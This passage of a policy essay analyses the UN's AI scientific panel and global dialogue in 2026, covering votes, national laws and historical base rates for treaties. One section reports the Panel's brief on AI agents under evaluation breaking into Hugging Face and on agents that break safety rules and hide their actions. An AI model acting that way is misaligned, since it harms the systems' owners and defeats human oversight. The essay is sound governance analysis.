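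Reactions to the report were mostly positive. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report's value lay in how quickly experts from different countries had reached consensus on core issues. This is a small sign of shared knowledge between rival countries, though a university does not speak for the Chinese government. Governments can still set the findings aside, although Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called them "impossible to set aside", according to the UN press release. His office coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

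### Who acts in the Panel's definition of AI

Critics object that the report's definition of AI hides the developers' responsibility. It describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and infer from inputs how to produce outputs. It doesn't mention companies, although people decide what a system learns from, which behaviour to reward and when to release it. Headings such as "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality" also leave out the developers, so a reader could think that the technology does these things by itself.

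The Panel does not seem to have replied directly, but the preliminary report contains much of an answer. It says that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and attributes it to choices made in development. It also rejects the idea that teaching the public about AI can replace developers' responsibility. The definition resembles the one in the EU's AI Act, which describes systems in similarly impersonal terms and then imposes duties on the companies that provide them. A text can therefore define AI impersonally and still say elsewhere who is responsible for it.

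The criticism has more force when applied to the report's warning that agents can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". That may be true when the harm occurs, but somebody chose to run the agent, gave it access to tools and set its limits. A developer facing a lawsuit could cite the UN's wording to suggest that nobody made those choices.

### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

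In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident and published it on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the Assembly.

According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Researchers had long named three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that differs from what the developers intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows the system to do so. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said that all three had now occurred together in a real system. Until then, much of the evidence had come from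 laboratory tests, which a sceptic could dismiss as artificial.

The brief draws two lessons. The first is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, a problem that stronger barriers around test systems would largely solve. The second is that agents trained with today's methods may pursue aims of their own, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. Stronger barriers would help against such agents only as long as they could not find a way around them. One incident cannot establish how common this behaviour is, but the brief also draws on wider research, and the Panel says that this was not an isolated observation.

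The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that agents will remain controllable. The press release is less cautiously worded, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". People were still able to stop the agents in this case, but they may not be able to in the next.

The Panel responded to an incident within months, while policymakers in Washington and several other capitals were already arguing about AI agents, so its findings had a relevance that many scientific assessments lack. But it published an unedited advance version, and it has no power to question witnesses or demand records. It had to rely on what the companies and outside researchers disclosed about the breach. Investigators in aviation, which the brief cites as a model for learning from incidents, have a legal right to the wreckage and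 the flight recorder.

According to the brief, keeping AI safe may no longer be a task only for company managers but also part of countries' collective security, because a failure in one company can spread across borders. In the UN, collective security is mainly the responsibility of the Security Council, and the Panel does not report to the Council.

### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, after months of consultations on several continents. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part. Two days is little time for so many. Three-minute statements from 170 governments would alone have taken eight and a half hours.

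The Panel presented its report there, but delegations had received it only five days before. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* still offers the full text only in English and French, though the summary is available in all six official UN languages. Few governments can have changed their delegations' instructions in response to the report, least of all those that had to read it in a foreign language.

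The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. In it, they argue that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", as quoted in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation, a New York University institute that favours multilateral work on AI. The summary identifies areas of broad agreement, and protecting children from AI-related harm is a prominent recurring theme.

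Agreement on protecting children is valuable, and the Panel's report had supplied figures on the scale of the abuse. It is also the easiest kind of agreement for governments to make, since hardly any state defends producing such images. Supporting child protection does not commit a state to any position on testing frontier models or limiting what AI agents may do.

The co-chairs concede in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). Those three cover most of what an international arrangement would have to settle, namely what it applies to, which problems come first and which body is in charge. The first Dialogue could leave all of them open because the co-chairs wrote the summary in their own name and did not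 need governments to agree to it.

### The vote on Russia's draft

Governments had to take a position in November, when Russia brought a resolution on both bodies to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and includes every member state. On 24 November the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN count reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ on remarks by deputy ambassador Dmitry Chumakov, gives 42 abstentions.

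Russia presented the draft as a way for governments to review the first year and confirm their support for the two bodies. The draft affirms the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI, and calls for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries. Chumakov said that during the negotiations other states had accused Russia of creating a parallel process, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology. He said Russia had cut the most disputed passages, but this was not enough.

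The opponents gave several reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. In support of the draft, Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating AI and setting the rules for it.

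Chumakov interpreted the result differently, saying that some states had opposed both giving priority to developing countries and expressing concern that a few companies and states hold most of the technology. He also said that Russia had not wanted to break the consensus. The state outlet Sputnik ran a blunter headline, *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

The EU's members, Britain, Canada, Norway and Switzerland rejected the Russian text about the Panel in November, but they had all supported the Panel itself in February, so the 57 votes against the text don't measure opposition to the Panel. Recorded votes have also become common in this committee, which used them to decide 12 of its 13 texts that day. But the split over AI was far deeper than most. For example, a resolution on trade, which the United States also opposed, passed by 134 to 3.

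The supporters were not united either. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. The 79 countries that voted in favour were about two fifths of the UN's members, far fewer than the 117 that had appointed the Panel.

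In this quarrel, governments argued mostly about development, open-source models and who may interpret the first year's results, and little about catastrophic risk. They could have these arguments without disputing the Panel's findings on agents or safety tests. The Panel still risks becoming associated with one side. Its report had documented the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, and that finding becomes harder to treat as neutral once Russia builds a resolution around the same concern.

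The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December 2026. It usually follows its committees' recommendations, since the same governments vote in both.

### "Common understandings" by May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the president of the Assembly appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. They have about six and a half months to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities of international AI governance, a task the first co-chairs did not have.

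The co-chairs' text will also be evidence for or against the Dialogue when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, and possibly the panel and the Dialogue, in September 2027. If the consultations fail, governments that consider the forum useless will have a good argument. The co-chairs therefore have a strong incentive to produce some agreed text, and the surest way to do so is to choose subjects on which nobody disagrees.

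The incentives therefore favour training for officials in developing countries and child protection over anything that affects frontier development. Governments might find a middle course on incidents, for example by agreeing on what counts as a serious AI incident and what a first report should contain. Such an agreement would mostly require coordination and would not oblige any developer to hold back a system. The Hugging Face breach has shown why such reports matter.

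The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the co-chairs use the Panel's work as a scientific guide for the consultations. But the Panel's first full report is due for the May meeting, and if it again appears only a few days before, the co-chairs will have to rely on the preliminary report and the briefs for most of their consultations.

The United States is the harder problem. It could not stop a majority in the Assembly from endorsing a text, but if it rejected that text, the country with most of the computing power would not share the others' understanding about frontier AI. If the co-chairs instead write a text that Washington can accept, it will probably leave out any role for the UN in overseeing AI, which many developing countries care about.

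### Decisions made elsewhere

In the second half of 2026, the governments and companies with the most direct influence on AI risk did a great deal, nearly all of it outside the two UN bodies. The United States and China, whose companies build almost all leading models, agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in September (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contained that commitment.

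These promises have little substance, and nobody outside the two governments can check them. But the talks bring together the two states that could restrain most frontier development, and the American government takes part willingly. There is no public evidence connecting the talks to the Panel's brief, which was also about human control of AI. Both governments had followed the summer's incidents in the news, and military uses lie outside the Panel's mandate.

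American states made rules that carry penalties. California has required developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York will require the same from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July with the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits would address the weakness the Panel had identified, that companies largely examine themselves. But Illinois enacted the law in the same month that the Panel published its report, so legislators must have drafted it before they could read the report.

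Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by early December, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up its AI legislation. No public evidence links these plans to the Panel either.

| Venue | Who takes part | Result in 2026 | Can it compel a developer? |
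|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | Two governments | Dialogue, incident channel, statements on human control | Only through each government's own powers |
| American states | Legislatures and governors | Disclosure, incident reports, audits from 2028 | Yes, with fines |
| The Dialogue | All UN members and others | Co-chairs' summary | No |

Many governments also discuss AI in other forums. The Center on International Cooperation lists the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD and the AI summits held in Britain, South Korea, France and India. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, reports that China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to coordinate policy and help developing countries. China can therefore support the UN's role while building an alternative. Mills also reports that Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a September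 declaration in favour of compulsory testing before release, which the United States, China and Britain did not sign. The article gets other facts about the UN wrong, so its account of the declaration may be unreliable.

The Security Council has heard about AI but has not publicly acted on the Panel's work. In November, Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours, EconoTimes reports. The Council can hold such briefings without the Panel.

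No company is known to have changed a model, a test or a release because of the Panel. The most notable offer of restraint came on 30 November, when OpenAI's leaders proposed to other laboratories that they all agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic answered within days with its own figures and criticisms. The two companies know far more about their unreleased systems than the Panel does, but they have a commercial interest in where any limit is set.

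The lack of visible influence after only five months is weak evidence about the future. Britain took about eight months to turn the climate panel's 2018 report into law, and it already had official advisers to interpret the science. Few governments have such advisers for AI. According to the preliminary report, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Those countries have the most to gain from the Panel's work, but most have little leverage over the companies it describes.

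## How far past forums can predict a new one

The Dialogue has met only once and the Panel has been publishing for only five months, so it is too early to judge either by its results. A forecast has to rely largely on how comparable bodies have done. Researchers have counted how many international organisations stay active and how many treaties achieve their aims. The UN's record with new technologies allows a similar but much rougher count.

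### Alive, dead or neither

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international organisations that set out to free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She checked whether each one still met, and used a standard economic model to predict how much its members would trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a "zombie" if it met but they traded less. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

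An organisation can move between these groups. The Arab Maghreb Union became a zombie in 1994 and counted as alive again in 2013, after its first full meeting in 18 years. The test can also mislead, because members may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organisation, and a zombie may do useful work on something other than trade. The West African group ECOWAS, for example, did little for trade but built a peacekeeping system that many consider Africa's most effective.

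Organisations in Gray's sample did better when their staff could act without constant approval from governments, and when their headquarters were in cities where good staff wanted to live. The AI bodies meet in Geneva and New York, which should help with recruitment, but they have little money and few powers of their own.

Over longer periods, many organisations do disappear. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* finds that 218 of 561 intergovernmental organisations, more than a third, died in the two centuries from 1815. But American hostility would not necessarily end the AI bodies. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, some withdrawals hasten an organisation's death, but the exit of a region's dominant state can also prompt reform or make the organisation more resilient.

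Survival is a weak measure of a forum's success. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, warns that a busy organisation may achieve little and that a dormant one may still be worth keeping. Her example is the body that Western governments set up in 1948 to coordinate American aid to Europe. It had lost its main purpose by the late 1950s, but its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD. She also distinguishes organisations that lack staff or money from those whose members will not authorise meaningful action. More money would help the first kind. The Panel and the Dialogue have both problems, but on limits to frontier AI, their members' unwillingness to authorise action is much the larger one.

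### What treaties have achieved

The broadest evidence on treaties comes from a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries, converted the results to a common scale and pooled the 82 better studies. According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

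Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This fits the earlier example of two states tempted to race, in which cheating stayed worthwhile if inspectors caught every breach but no penalty followed.

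Two other results seem to count against the UN. Treaties negotiated through its agencies had no measurable effect, but those negotiated through economic organisations had one, and larger forums tended to produce weaker results. But economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, the kind that worked best, so the first result may reflect the subject more than the forum. Another result is more encouraging for a forum like the Dialogue. Treaties had larger effects around the time of signing than after they entered into force, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating may itself change how governments behave. It is also possible that governments sign once they have already decided to change.

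The review can also miss treaties that worked. Researchers can measure a treaty's effect most easily by comparing members with non-members, but this hardly works for the ozone treaty because every country joined. "No measurable effect" can therefore mean either that a treaty failed or that the available studies could not detect its success.

### Thirteen cases and three questions

The UN processes described so far give a cruder estimate, but from cases closer to AI. For each process, the table shows whether governments in the forum adopted a binding rule within ten years of taking up the subject, whether the leading states joined it, and whether states or companies changed their conduct, with the UN process as a likely cause. "Disputed" means that a reasonable person could give the opposite answer.

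| Case | Binding rule? | Leading states joined? | Conduct changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | No |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | Yes (disputed) |
| Landmines | Yes | Yes (disputed) | No (disputed) |
| Cluster munitions | No (disputed) | No | No (disputed) |
| Internet names | No | No | No (disputed) |
| Telecommunications treaty of 2012 | Yes | No | No |
| Modified crops | Yes | No | No (disputed) |
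| Gene drives | No | No | No |
| Human cloning | No | No | No |
| Heritable genome editing | No | No | No (disputed) |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | No (disputed) |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greenhouse gases | Yes | Yes (disputed) | No (disputed) |

Most of the disputes are about who deserves credit. Judging the UN's record on landmines and cluster munitions depends on whether it gets credit for treaties that states wrote elsewhere after its own forum had disappointed them. The main military powers accepted the UN's restrictions on landmines but stayed out of the full ban. On climate, the United States joined the 1992 convention but never the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets. The biological weapons ban failed to restrain the Soviet Union but may have restrained many others. A sceptic could also attribute the American decision on blinding lasers more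 to Congress and campaigners than to the UN talks.

Laplace's rule turns such counts into an estimate for the next case. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The rule assumes that, before any cases are seen, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Conduct changed in 2 of 13 cases, so the estimated chance that it changes in the next is (2 + 1) / (13 + 2), or 20%.

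| Question | Yes answers | Estimate | If every disputed answer is no | If every disputed answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | 7 of 13 | 53% | 53% | 60% |
| Leading states joined | 5 of 13 | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| Conduct changed | 2 of 13 | 20% | 13% | 67% |

The estimate for binding rules hardly changes, because anyone can check whether a treaty exists. The estimate for conduct, which matters most for AI risk, ranges from 13% to 67% depending on who gets the credit. Even if everyone agreed on the answers, 13 cases would be too few for a precise estimate. With two successes and the same starting assumption, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 6% and 39%.

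The 20% figure is also not the chance that the Panel or the Dialogue will change what developers do, because in both successful cases governments negotiated a binding rule that the leading states joined, and neither AI body can negotiate such a rule. The closest matches in the table are the Internet Governance Forum and the World Health Organization's committee on genome editing, which also had no power to make rules. Whether either one changed conduct is disputed. Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of success if neither did and 75% if both did, so these two cases provide almost no basis for a prediction.

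### Which cases count

The sample is small and hand-picked. It omits several well-known successes, including the treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, on chemical weapons and on nuclear weapons in orbit. It also omits radio, because states had agreed on binding rules for it about four decades before the UN existed. Counting these three treaties and radio as cases of changed conduct would raise the estimate from 20% to 37%. Counting the failed inspection protocol for biological weapons as a separate case would lower it slightly.

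The cases are also less independent than the formula assumes. Four of the 13 took place in the same weapons convention, where any party could block a decision, so their outcomes partly reflect that one rule.

Defenders of the UN can object that it receives the hardest problems, since governments that can settle something between themselves rarely take it to a forum of 193 countries. This is a good reason not to conclude from the table that the UN is bad at its job. It is a much weaker reason to expect the UN to succeed at restraining frontier AI, which is also a hard problem. For easier parts of AI governance, such as making incident reports compatible, the table is probably too pessimistic.

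### Agreements that ask for little

A different selection effect makes the record look better than it is. In the early 1990s several scholars observed that states mostly obey their treaties, even without penalties. They concluded that violations usually come from unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that help and transparency work better than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept the observation but not the conclusion. They compare governments to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise tend to choose treaties they already expect to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it, which they call its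 depth.

Their model shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100% and agree to cut it. Either can break the deal and gain until the other raises its own tariff in response. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A 5% cut holds if each side would respond to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. With the model's numbers, even the threat of a permanent trade war cannot sustain cuts of more than about 37%.

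The argument explains much of the pattern in the table, where governments adopted seven binding rules but only the one on ozone clearly changed their conduct. It also means a future AI treaty could be shallow even if the United States and China sign it. The older view still partly holds for countries that want to regulate AI but lack the specialists to do it, and the Panel can help them.

Selection may also make enforcement look more effective in the 2022 review than it is, because states probably accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply. Adding penalties to a treaty they dislike might just keep them from joining.

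### AI moves faster

None of these technologies changed as quickly as AI. The treaties on biological weapons and biosafety each took about four years to negotiate. If the length of software tasks that leading agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will double seven to twelve times in four years. By the end of the talks, negotiators would be dealing with a different kind of system from the one they started with. Evidence may also lag behind the technology. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the Panel warned that proof of a danger may come too late for governments to act on it.

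AI's speed therefore makes the table's ten-year standard too generous. Several of the seven binding rules might have arrived too late if their subjects had changed as fast as AI. But rapid change could also alter governments' interests quickly, since a government that sees little reason for restraint one year may see an AI system do something frightening the next.

### What Chernobyl changed

If AI causes a disaster, governments may accept what they had long refused. Nuclear power is the best test of this idea. In the mid-1960s, work on a multilateral agreement to help countries after a nuclear accident failed. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania revived interest, but governments expected a binding agreement to take too long and started with guidelines, according to *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and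 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, which works with the UN, issued two sets of guidelines in 1984 and 1985.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986) records that its board decided on 21 May to have government experts draft two agreements, one on early warning and one on emergency help. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* reports that experts from 62 countries produced both drafts within five weeks. Governments adopted the two conventions on 26 September, five months after the accident, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed them. The early warning convention took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

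A forecast based on the previous twenty years would have been badly wrong about those conventions, though less wrong about nuclear safety as a whole. The conventions require states to warn one another and to cooperate on help, which is a light burden. Cameron, in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, calls them a considerable achievement but also sees them as a sign that governments were determined to keep control of nuclear matters at home.

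A binding treaty on how to run reactors safely followed only in June 1994, eight years after the accident. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land and has no penalties. Its parties report on their own safety measures and review one another's reports every three years. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined, and the parties concluded that all those present at that year's review were complying. Some had made real improvements, but by the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, perfect compliance is easier when a treaty leaves so much to each state.

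For AI, the closest equivalent to the 1986 conventions would be a duty to report serious incidents that could affect other countries. The nuclear negotiators moved quickly partly because they could build on earlier guidelines. If the Dialogue agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident, its text could go unused for years and then become the basis of a treaty within months of a disaster. Preparing such a text may be one of the most useful things a weak forum can do. A disaster would be much less likely to produce inspections of AI developers that quickly.

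Chernobyl may also be an unusually favourable example. The radiation crossed borders within days, other countries could measure it, and nobody could seriously blame anything but the reactor. After an AI disaster, a developer might dispute whether its system was responsible, as Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. Covid-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, but governments took until 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that most tools for checking countries' preparations still rely on voluntary reviews or governments' own reports.

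### What forecasters and experts expect

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's predictions. In mid-2025 its forecasters gave a 19% chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, rising to 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040 (Metaculus, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). The 2035 figure is near the bottom of the table's range for leading states joining a rule. It only weakly confirms that range, since the forecasters probably had many of the same precedents in mind.

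Small changes in a question's wording can change the forecast considerably. In *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, Metaculus asked only whether the two countries would sign such a treaty. In January 2025, its 19 forecasters gave this a 35% chance by 2030 and a 59% chance by 2035, almost twice the other question's chances. Signing is easier than ratifying, especially in the United States, where ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But the group was small and the two forecasts were months apart, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

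A third question, Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023), was about an agency to oversee the most powerful AI systems, on the model of the IAEA. In December 2024, it showed a 50% chance of one before 2030. That looks too high now, because the United States has since voted against the Panel's membership and rejected international control of AI. However, its new talks with China make a bilateral agreement somewhat more plausible. None of the three questions covered whether an agreement would come from the UN or change what developers do.

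Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026 were more pessimistic about governance in general. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports that 75% expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over states by 2035, and almost 70% expected frontier AI laboratories to be the most powerful of these actors. If they are right, an agreement among governments will control less of the problem each year, whichever forum produces it.

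The survey also suggests why a strong treaty might divide the UN. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 43% of respondents said a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands, perhaps because they expected it to limit who may have the technology, as some nuclear agreements do. Developing countries want more access to AI, so they would have good reason to oppose such a treaty.

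Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, is more hopeful about the Panel. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, he argues that the climate and biodiversity bodies show how an assessment can spur collective action when it is both scientifically credible and politically legitimate, and that bodies that lose this balance decline. His view is conditional, and he gives no probability. The rise in emissions suggests that credibility and legitimacy are not enough.
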